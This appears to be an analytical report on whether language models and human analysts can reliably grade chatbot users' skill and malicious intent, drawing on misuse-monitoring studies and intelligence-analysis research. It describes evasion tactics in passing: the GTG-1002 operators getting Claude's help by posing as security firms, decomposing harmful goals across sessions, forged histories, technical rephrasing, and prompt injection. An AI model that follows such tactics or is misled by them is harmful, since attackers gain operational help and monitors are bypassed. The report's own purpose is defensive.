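Even a perfect reader of text would have trouble working out how much of the skill in a transcript belongs to the user. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can copy a question full of jargon from the web and look like an expert. The assistant also contributes skill, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago the range of techniques their typical attacker used might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation.

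A model's grade of a user's expertise can depend heavily on which side of the conversation it reads. Palta and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade each user's expertise twice, once from the user's messages and once from Copilot's replies. The grade from the replies was higher in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.2%. The share graded as novices was 64% from the messages and 26% from the replies.

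Palta and colleagues interpret the higher grades as Copilot overestimating its users. This is plausible because a grade based on the replies measures the audience Copilot seemed to be writing for. But the grades based on users' own words may also be too low, because people often type short, simple questions about things they know well. In Park and colleagues' study, a student who claimed to be an expert in computer science asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling methods, and the text-only model graded the student a novice because the request was so broad.

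Two invented users each ask a coding agent to find out which of their company's 200 servers still have a known security flaw. Maya is a novice. She pastes three technical paragraphs from a security bulletin, adds "check all our servers for this", and then types "ok" and "continue" while the agent writes and debugs 400 lines of code. Tom is an expert. He types "scan all 200 for it", looks at the first results, and adds, "Banner's wrong, they backport fixes. Check the package version." He has noticed that the agent is relying on the version number each server gives in its banner. Some suppliers fix a flaw without changing that number, so the agent is reporting safe servers as vulnerable.

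| What the rater looks at | Maya, a novice | Tom, an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished code | Advanced | Advanced |
| The length and vocabulary of the user's messages | Proficient, because of the pasted bulletin | Beginner, because he writes so little |
| What the user added that the agent and pasted sources did not supply | No evidence of skill | Strong evidence of skill |

The two users look equally skilled if a rater grades the code, and they rank in the wrong order if the rater grades the style of their messages. Only grading what each user contributed ranks them correctly. To do this, a rater could mark where each part of the transcript came from, then grade the user's corrections, constraints and decisions.

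This method can show that someone is skilled but not that they are unskilled. If the agent had checked the package versions from the start, Tom would have had nothing to correct, and his transcript would have contained as little evidence of skill as Maya's. As coding agents improve, they leave fewer mistakes for experts to catch, so evidence of users' skill will probably become scarcer. A grading scale for users of these tools therefore needs an "unknown" level separate from "novice".

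Whether a company should grade the user's own skill depends on the decision it is making. If it wants to know how much damage an account could do, it should look at what the user and the agent can achieve together. The finished code is reasonable evidence of that, and by that measure Maya is not far behind Tom. If the company is checking a user's claim to be a professional penetration tester, it needs to know what the user can do alone, and the finished code is very weak evidence of that.

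## Can a language model tell whether a user means harm?

Language models usually recognise malice when a user states it or makes it obvious. They are much less reliable on dual-use requests, where a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words, and even a better model couldn't tell the two apart without more evidence. Models also differ widely in their judgments. In a test of six models on the same queries, one graded 13% as benign and another graded 81% as benign.

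### Harmful content, harmful intent and ability

When a rater marks an account as malicious, the grade may mean that the content could do harm, that the user wants to do harm, or that the user is able to. Often only some of these are true.

| Invented case | Could the content do harm? | Does the user mean harm? | Could the user carry it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A penetration tester asks for a working exploit against a client's mail server | Yes | No | Yes |
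| A fraudster asks for a polite payment reminder, to which he will add his own bank details | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| An angry teenager asks how to shut down the national power grid | Only if the answer is detailed | Perhaps, for an afternoon | No |

A filter for harmful content would block the tester but not the fraudster. A rater looking only for hostile intent might rate the teenager as similar to the fraudster, although the teenager poses no danger to the grid.

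Some tests of dual-use behaviour measure only the content of a request. *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of 430 security tasks into three phases: explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit. The help becomes more operational with each phase. But a security tester may need the exploit, and a skilled criminal may need only the explanation, so the phase of a request is a poor guide to whether the user means harm.

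### Why the words of a request can't settle intent

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues built a set of 45 neutral queries and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. One query asks for classic jokes. The person asking could be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group.

When a benign user and a malicious user send the same query, a rater that sees only the query has to grade them alike. If it must choose between "benign" and "malicious", it will be right about exactly one person in each such pair, for an overall accuracy of 50%. This limit is the same for small models, large models and human experts, so the only defensible grade for such a request is "unclear".

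Real requests usually contain some clues, and the rules of probability give the weight they deserve:

odds of malice after reading = odds before reading × (how often malicious users write this ÷ how often benign users write this)

If malicious and benign users write a request equally often, reading it doesn't change the odds that the user is malicious. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask about some security tool is malicious, and malicious users are four times as likely as the others to phrase the question in a certain way. For a user who phrases it that way, the odds of being malicious rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is only about a 4% chance.

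Wording can also change a user's apparent intent when the request stays the same. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the version written in dry engineering language and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material. A user who means harm could exploit this by phrasing a request in technical language.

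### What other evidence can add

An account's history may reveal a plan that no single message does. An attacker can split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and *Magnet* (2026) reports that some models failed to catch these requests when they were spread over separate sessions, which is a good reason to look at whole accounts. But an account full of questions about malware may belong to a malware analyst.

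Parts of a conversation history may even be fake. Developers who connect their own software to a model typically send it the conversation so far, and they can insert replies the model never gave. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) does this in an experiment on security requests, placing before each request a forged history in which the assistant has already accepted or refused it twice. A rater would need the company's logs to know which replies were real.

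The target can be better evidence, because an investigator can find out who owns it. Someone who probes the networks of 30 unrelated organisations looks suspicious. But security testers attack other people's systems for a living, and many companies offer rewards to strangers who find flaws in theirs. Ownership can also make an attack look innocent, since a disgruntled employee may attack a network he is allowed to use.

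The signs that a user is authorised are often just words in a prompt. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend networks, counts six terms as strong signals of authorised work, including "authorized" and "training exercise", and others as weak signals, including "pentest" and "our network". These lists may be good enough for sorting prompts from known defenders, but an attacker can type any of the terms. Checking identities gives firmer evidence, though a criminal can steal a vetted researcher's login. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving vetted researchers dual-use help, therefore also recommends that companies monitor how they use it.

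A stated purpose is the easiest evidence to fake. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates innocent users whom a model has misunderstood. It instructs a language model to write "natural and credible" explanations for them, and a criminal could do the same. GTG-1002's operators got substantial help from Claude by saying they worked for security firms. A stated malicious purpose is much stronger evidence, because few innocent people have a reason to state one outside jokes and fiction. Innocent and malicious users would both state an innocent purpose, so it should change the grade very little unless someone outside the conversation, such as the tester's client, confirms it.

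### Six models grade the same queries

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to grade the intent behind each query as definitely benign, unclear (dual-use) or definitely malicious. This is the most direct test of whether models agree about intent.

The first group had about 300 queries, which were requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people. The researchers took 50 of these from an existing safety benchmark and had GPT-4o mini make five variants of each with different names, places and currencies. The second group had 56 queries about violence, extremism, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

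| Model | Advice and decisions: benign | Dual-use | Malicious | Violence and crime: benign | Dual-use | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 25% | 29% | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 29% | 3% | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 14% | 13% | 2% | 20% | 79% |
| Command A | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 16% | 3% | 7% | 35% | 58% |
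| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The "malicious" columns are what remains after subtracting the other two, so they include a few queries that a model failed to grade.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report these shares but not how often two models gave the same query the same grade. However, Llama graded 81% of the advice queries as benign and Gemma only 13%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 68%. If each query had come from a different user, Gemini would have marked about 88 people as malicious and Command A 3.

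The models' grades were much closer on the violent queries, and no model graded more than 7% of them as benign. That is reassuring for a company that only wants to separate benign requests from the rest, but less so for one that penalizes users whose queries are graded "definitely malicious", because Llama gave that grade to 58% of the violent queries and Gemma to 94%. A simple correction for how severely each model grades would not remove the differences, because Gemini was the most likely to grade the advice queries as malicious but tied with Llama for the highest share of violent queries graded benign.

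There were no correct answers to check the grades against, and the instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. Each model had to assess how far a query presents a safety risk, then express the result as a grade of the user's intent. One advice query asks whether a named 29-year-old software engineer qualifies for a credit card. It may be risky to let a model decide that, but the person asking is most likely a bank employee or the applicant. One model could grade the risk and another the person's intent while both followed the instructions.

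Translating the queries into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi changed the grades less than switching models did. The share of advice queries that each model graded benign varied by about 6 to 14 percentage points across the six languages. Llama Guard 4, a classifier that Meta built for safety checks, varied more, rating 71% of the advice queries safe in French and 30% in Hindi. Individual grades can change even when the totals stay similar, so even the steadier models may have graded some users differently depending on the language.

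The study's other results concern GPT-4o mini's answers to the queries, so they aren't evidence about how well models grade intent. The six models judged whether each answer was safe. Their agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two raters), was −0.04 for the advice queries and 0.60 for the violent ones.

GPT-4o mini also rewrote each advice answer in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict first. Each model's safety judgments across versions of the same answer agreed with an alpha of between 0.08 and 0.65. Translation could also change a judgment. Gemini judged an estimate of one woman's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, because it lacked a disclaimer. The study didn't test whether rewording a query would change a model's grade of the user's intent.

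### Training on people's descriptions of intent

Models may do better if they first learn to describe what a user wants. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students read 1,275 prompts, write a one-sentence description of each user's goal and grade the prompt for harm. The researchers chose prompts that an earlier set of classifiers could not easily classify. About 70% were adversarial, meaning they were worded to disguise the request or get around a model's safety rules.

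They then trained small models to write out the intent before grading a prompt as safe or harmful. The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. In the cleanest comparison, on two sets of validation prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.750 when trained to write the intent and then the grade, and 0.668 when trained on the grade alone.

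The best version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for a correct grade and for stating an intent close to the student's description. It averaged 0.836 across five safety benchmarks. The same training without the reward for intent averaged 0.818, so that reward brought a small improvement. The much larger GPT-5.4, with no special training for the task, averaged 0.815.

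Ferrao and colleagues checked whether three more advanced versions of their simplest trained model corrected its mistakes. All three also got 27 to 34% of those cases wrong, depending on the dataset. Any single version would leave more mistakes uncorrected, because this count excludes those that even one version corrected. In one case that every model classified as safe, although it was labeled harmful, a self-described civil engineer asked how to destroy a massive antique structure in a controlled way.

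The larger problem is that the models became better at predicting how a reader would interpret a request, which may not be what the user meant. The students saw only the prompt, and their guidelines told them not to assume any motivation beyond what the text supported. The "true intents" of the title are therefore careful readers' inferences, and the readers often differed. When two or more students graded the same prompt as safe or harmful, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. It is unknown whether the models also became better at identifying malicious people, and they could not have done so for the jokes query.

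Two related projects have similar limits. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence analysis and trains a model to weigh a benign and a hostile reading of the whole conversation before it answers. This is a sensible guard against jumping to conclusions, but Claude wrote the training labels, so the model learned Claude's readings. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), a model sorted conversations into benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. Its macro-F1 was 43% when it saw only the conversation, and only 45% when it also saw the organisation's raw description of what its AI agent was for. Turning that description into an explicit profile of the agent's purpose and limits helped more, but such a profile describes the agent's job and doesn't reveal the user's motives.

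### Conversations in which the goal is known

To test whether a model's grade of a user's intent is valid, researchers need cases in which they know what the user wanted, so in the recent tests they assigned the goals themselves.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 conversations with a harmful goal and 583 with a benign one. In the harmful conversations, a simulated user splits the goal into 3 to 13 smaller requests, and an AI agent carries them out with its tools. A second model, the monitor, reads along and rates how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10.

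A monitor detected harmful conversations better when it was given more of the conversation. Given only the agent's latest message, it scored a random harmful conversation higher than a random benign one 90% of the time. Given the whole conversation so far, it did so 95% of the time. With false alarms limited to 10% of benign conversations, it caught 78% of harmful ones from the latest message alone and 94% from the whole conversation so far.

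These figures show that a model can recognise a harmful plan once enough of it is visible. They are weaker evidence about dual-use requests, because the benign users in the test had different goals from the harmful ones and so made different requests. A language model also wrote the agent's side of every conversation and every tool result. Pramod and colleagues warn that good performance on their benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would work against a deliberate adversary.

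The monitors often flagged conversations too early. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first flag to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The best monitor did this in half of the harmful conversations, and most of the misses were early, often on preparatory steps. A real investigator would often have only those steps to go on at that point, though an early flag might still count as a success if the aim is only to tell whether the user is malicious, since the simulated user had a harmful goal all along. In 1 of the 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

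An agent's log can also contain harm that the user never asked for. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Pramod and colleagues included 2,828 conversations built around such attacks. A monitor that judged the overall intent of the tasks did little better than chance on these conversations, while one that judged the agent's actions did very well. Catching the harmful act is the right way to stop the damage, but it would be a mistake to count the act against the user, who is the victim.

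*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a moderator model questioned AI agents on a simulated social network to gather more evidence of their intent. Each agent had either no hidden agenda or one of four: promoting a product, pushing a political narrative, extracting information or spreading spam. The moderator estimated the probability of each intent from the agent's post, then asked up to three fixed questions. After each answer, it estimated how likely that wording would be under each intent and updated the probabilities, much as in the odds formula above.

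Asking questions worked better than reading the post alone. The method reached a composite F1 of 0.736, 22% above the best alternative, and 0.684 on material unlike what the researchers had tuned it on. It is still far too inaccurate to be the sole basis for a penalty. It is also unclear how well the method would work on people, who can ask a chatbot for a suitable answer or stop replying. No published test on this scale has used human users whose real intentions the researchers knew.

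### Judging the answer instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues argue that a model should base its response less on what the user intends and more on whether its own answer is safe. They note that intent can be "relatively subjective", and that their own classifier tends to be strict, marking some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. Safe-completion training instead teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can.

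During training, one grader scores each answer for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the product:

reward = h × s

Suppose the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). With invented numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model can therefore learn to prefer the general explanation without having to identify whether the user is a chemist or a bomber.

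Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, was about as safe on malicious ones, and was more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, although those two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI still takes intent into account when a user clearly states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise give.

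In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 480 people took on a benign or malicious motive and rated a chatbot's answers. The motive hardly affected the ratings. General information without actionable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal, so honest users lose less when a cautious model answers this way instead of refusing.

But judging an answer also has problems. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, and worded each dual-use request in five ways. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely for only 53% of the tasks. For another 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

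Even high-level answers on the requested topic were unsafe 58% of the time, because they could still reveal weak points or useful strategies. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were unsafe 19% of the time. These rates depend on harm grades from another model, whose scores for dual-use answers were further from the human average than a single person's typically were.

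Even with perfect safe completions, a company would still have to decide what to do about an account. A student and a would-be attacker may receive the same harmless overview, so the company can't use it to tell them apart. If the model gives a dangerous answer to an ambiguous question, the model is at fault, and the user may have done nothing wrong. A patient attacker can also combine many individually safe answers into a harmful result.

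The difference between judging an agent's actions and judging a user's intent is clearest when the agent refuses a request. Pramod and colleagues made copies of their harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies. The researchers count those flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But an investigator deciding whether to keep the user's account open would reasonably want to see them, since the user's goal was just as harmful as in the original conversations.

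A company can ban a user for their conduct, but deciding whether to report planned violence to the police requires judging their intent. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the user was planning an attack even if every reply from ChatGPT had been safe.

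## How consistent are human intelligence analysts?

To check a model's grades of skill and intent, a company usually compares them with the judgments of experienced analysts. Intelligence analysts have long done similar work, using reports that may be incomplete or false to judge what hidden people can do and intend to do. Psychologists have tested how consistent such judgments are, though with battlefield reports, written analyses and political forecasts rather than chatbot accounts.

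Intelligence analysts usually rank cases in a similar order but disagree widely about what a particular grade means. One person's scores against a written standard can be too unreliable to use alone, while the average of several people's scores is fairly reliable. If a company treats one investigator's grade as the correct answer, it will sometimes mark a model wrong when the investigator made the mistake.

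### What "a fair chance" meant to Kennedy

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff described this in their report to President Kennedy only as "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

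Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis at the CIA, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. His office had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed giving a few expressions fixed numerical meanings, such as about 75% for "probable".

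Kent's colleagues had agreed on a phrase but meant different probabilities by it. Two investigators could likewise both mark an account as "possibly malicious" when one means a 20% chance and the other 80%. The company would count this as agreement, and kappa would rise.

A CIA survey described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

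Readers can also fill in a vague report with their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses research in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts, so they were probably not just reporting what the documents meant. Anyone reviewing a model-written summary of an account faces the same risk. If the summary says that the user "may be preparing an attack", a suspicious reviewer and a relaxed one can each find support for their existing view.

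### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed a grading system during the Second World War that NATO still uses. The system, known as the Admiralty code, gives each incoming report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the grader can't judge. "Reliability" here means the source's record of being right, not agreement between raters.

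Graders are supposed to judge the letter and the number separately, much as a company might want separate grades for skill and intent, but in practice they often merge them. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed in 1968. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%, so the grades did little to help a commander decide which reports to believe.

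In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave to sources and information with the answers their instructors considered correct. The officers' grades differed from these answers about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information. A flow diagram that led the officers through a series of simple questions did not improve their grading.

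Samet tested how people interpret the codes after someone else has assigned them. His 37 participants were Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, and they did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they saw only the letter or only the number and estimated the probability of each possible grade on the other scale. Ten treated the scales as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected a good source to go with credible information and a bad source with doubtful information. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

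Merging the scales is partly reasonable, because an analyst who knows nothing about a report except its source can best judge whether it is true by how often that source has been right. A correlation between the two grades therefore does not by itself show that one impression has distorted the other. But there is no comparable reason to infer malice from skill, so if a rater's grades for skill and intent nearly always match, the company should check whether the rater has found separate evidence for each.

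The captains also assigned probabilities to the labels. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true ranged from 40% to 80%, as did their estimates for a "possibly true" report. But they mostly agreed on how to rank the combinations of letters A to E and numbers 1 to 5. When they gave probabilities for all 25, the correlation between two captains' rankings averaged 0.89.

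Agreement on how to rank accounts is enough for sorting a review queue, but not for enforcement. If a company restricts every account graded above a 60% chance of malice, one user could lose access while another keeps it on the same evidence, depending on who graded them.

Even individual captains were not fully consistent. In another task, they chose which of two reports was more likely to be true, and about a third of the choices did not clearly follow from the probabilities the same captain had given the two codes. These results probably overstate the group's consistency, because Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, on the grounds that their answers were incoherent.

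Samet wanted to replace both scales with a single probability that the report is true. The captains already gave the number much more weight than the letter. On average, they gave a report a 75% chance of being true if it came from an unreliable source but other sources had confirmed it, and only a 38% chance if it came from a completely reliable source but seemed improbable.

The code's users may not do much better today. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public rated combinations of letters and numbers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. The two groups behaved similarly. An earlier study had found analysts less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in E1, but this result depended on the measure of error. With a different measure, analysts were most consistent on codes that conflicted slightly, such as A3. A company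 that reports one reliability figure for its graders should check that another reasonable measure gives the same result.

### Fifteen raters and the US standards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the United States set out standards for intelligence analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Officials grade reports with a rubric that defines poor, fair, good and excellent work for most of the criteria.

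Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested whether different people would give the same grades using this rubric. They recruited 15 humanities postgraduates who had marked essays before but had never used the rubric. In a two-hour training session, the raters graded sample reports and resolved their disagreements. Each then graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, without discussing them.

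The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which for this purpose can be read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports and not from the raters. For a single rater it was only 0.37, which is conventionally "poor". Averaging the scores of several raters helped a great deal. A standard formula predicts the improvement, where r is the reliability of one rater and n is the number of raters:

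reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three raters, this gives 3 × 0.366 / (1 + 2 × 0.366) ≈ 0.63. The observed figure was 0.61.

| Raters averaged | Predicted reliability | Observed reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging works because the quality of a report affects every rater's score, while a misreading or bad mood affects only one rater's. The more raters there are, the more these errors cancel out.

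Unreliable raters also limit how well a model can appear to perform. By the same formula applied to the ARiES correlation, a flawless grader would correlate at about √0.37 ≈ 0.61 with one of these raters, 0.78 with the average of three and 0.95 with the average of fifteen. A company that compared its model with only one such expert could mistake an excellent model for a mediocre one.

Better criteria can improve reliability as much as extra raters do. Raters applied the rubric's criterion on the use of visual information very inconsistently. Removing it raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same gain as doubling the number of raters.

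The raters' complaints suggest why the rest of the rubric was hard to apply. Some couldn't tell "fair" from "good" because the difference depended on phrases such as "considerable" detail. One noticed that two criteria overlapped, so reports that did well on one usually did well on the other. Others felt they had to reward headings and neat layout, or give a high score to a report that hadn't answered the question. Most were still somewhat or fairly confident in their grades.

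The graders were not professional analysts, and grading the reasoning in a report is a different task from grading a person who may be lying. So 0.37 is not an estimate of how well a company's investigators agree. Investigators have more experience, which may help, but real accounts are messier than self-contained exercises. The experiment is a good reason to measure how well investigators agree before using their grades to evaluate a model. The Melbourne researchers also had no outcomes to check the grades against.

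### Forecasts that came true

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined almost seven years of internal reports from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The unit's 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

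Of the analysts' 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. They also gave events that happened a higher probability than events that didn't in about 94% of pairings, counting ties as half. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time, judging from the variation in outcomes that Mandel and Barnes report. Malicious users are much rarer than either outcome was in this study, so the 94% can't be compared with an accuracy figure for detecting them.

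The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Things they called 75% likely tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that moves every probability f away from 50%:

adjusted probability = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The adjustment changes a forecast of 75% to about 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The researchers chose the adjustment's value of 2.2 to fit these same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own analysts. Likewise, a company that calibrates one language model and then replaces it would need to study the new model before reusing the adjustment.

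Each forecast went through a manager and often through other experts, so these results reflect an organisation's work and don't show that individual analysts are consistent. Mandel and Barnes also didn't have several analysts make the same forecast separately, so we can't tell from their data how often analysts would have agreed. But the results do suggest that expert judgments can be very good when people must state them precisely and defend them to a sceptical reader.

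A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them into numbers. It again found good discrimination and calibration, with some underconfidence. Another objection is that analysts chose many of their own forecasts and could have picked easy ones, but the study found no evidence that the topics were easy.

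Mandel and Barnes left about 20% of the numerical forecasts out of their main results because the outcomes were ambiguous, usually as a result of imprecise wording. Two experts coded the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both coded. Experts will disagree more about whether a stranger meant harm than about whether a public event happened.

### Structured techniques have disappointed

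Agencies have tried to make analysts more careful by giving them set procedures. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is supposed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first guess.

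In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method (ACH) or not. The trained analysts didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 people received evidence of varying quality. ACH users were no more coherent than people who used no technique,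 and both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence.

Part of the trouble is that ACH has no natural place for base rates. Dhami and colleagues point out that its conclusions depart from the rules of probability when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Suppose a user asks a model to scan a network and write an exploit. Both requests are consistent with a penetration tester and with a criminal, so an ACH table would show no evidence against either explanation and rank them equally, even if 99 of every 100 people who make such requests are testers.

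An analyst using the table can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user claims to work for a security firm and later sends a document with the firm's name on it. The user may have written both, but an analyst who enters them on separate lines could easily treat them as independent confirmation.

ACH may still be useful as a reminder to consider an innocent explanation. But a company shouldn't assume that filling in a table makes a rater more accurate, or that prompting a model to argue both sides before giving a grade does.

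Arithmetic on the analysts' estimates improved accuracy more than the technique did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61% without requiring the analysts to think differently.

### Applying this to user grades

A company could adopt several of these lessons with little effort. The most useful is to replace general labels with statements that a second person can check. All the entries in the invented form below concern the same account.

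| What the rater judges | Hard to check | Easier to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Highly sophisticated | Twice corrected the agent's technical mistakes without a hint |
| Intent | Probably malicious | 70% chance that the user plans to enter a network without permission |
| Possible harm | Serious | Could stop a clinic's bookings for a day |
| Strength of the evidence | Medium confidence | Read the full log, but nobody has confirmed who owns the network |

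If raters give numbers, the company can see when two of them disagree, though the numbers don't make the judgments correct. Each number also has to measure something specific, because a score of 7 out of 10 for "risk" could mean a probable attacker who can do little damage or an unlikely one who could do a great deal.

For this reason the form has separate questions about how likely the user is to mean harm, how bad the harm would be and how good the evidence is. The Admiralty code shows that requiring two ratings doesn't guarantee two separate judgments. Under US guidance, analysts should likewise assess probability and confidence independently, although a 99% probability leaves hardly any room for low confidence. Asking what the rater hasn't seen avoids this problem and gives the next investigator something to follow up.

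Raters should write down their grades before they talk to one another or see the model's grade. Otherwise the first opinion can influence the rest, and averaging the grades removes much less error. Discussion may still help. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) studied a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information and reasons both predicted greater accuracy. Investigators could grade a case alone, discuss it and then grade it again. The company would use the first grades to measure reliability and could base its decision on the second.

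It should also record how cases turn out, which intelligence agencies have been slow to do. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know what biases they have. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives some reasons tracking accuracy is difficult in national security: important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty, and the most important judgments are often classified.

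AI companies have a further problem, because banning a user may prevent the act that would have shown the grade to be right. They can still record successful appeals, employers' confirmations of users' stories, and later evidence from victims or the police. They would also need to investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts, because otherwise the record would include few of the attackers they missed.

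Without data on outcomes, a company may use easier tests to judge a model's grades. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) finds that agencies have judged analysis by whether it met their standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker, and that none of the three is sufficient. A grade of intent could follow the rubric perfectly and lead to a quick ban even though the user was innocent.

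### Copies of one model are not fifteen analysts

Fifteen gradings from Claude would cost far less than fifteen investigators, but averaging them would remove only the errors that differ from one grading to the next. Copies of one model share their training, their instructions and many of their mistakes, so averaging would leave those mistakes in place.

Suppose that 40% of the variation in a model's grades reflects real differences between users, 30% comes from mistakes that every copy makes and 30% is random. Averaging 15 copies divides only the random part by 15, which leaves 2 of the original 30 points:

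share that reflects real differences = 40 / (40 + 30 + 2) ≈ 56%

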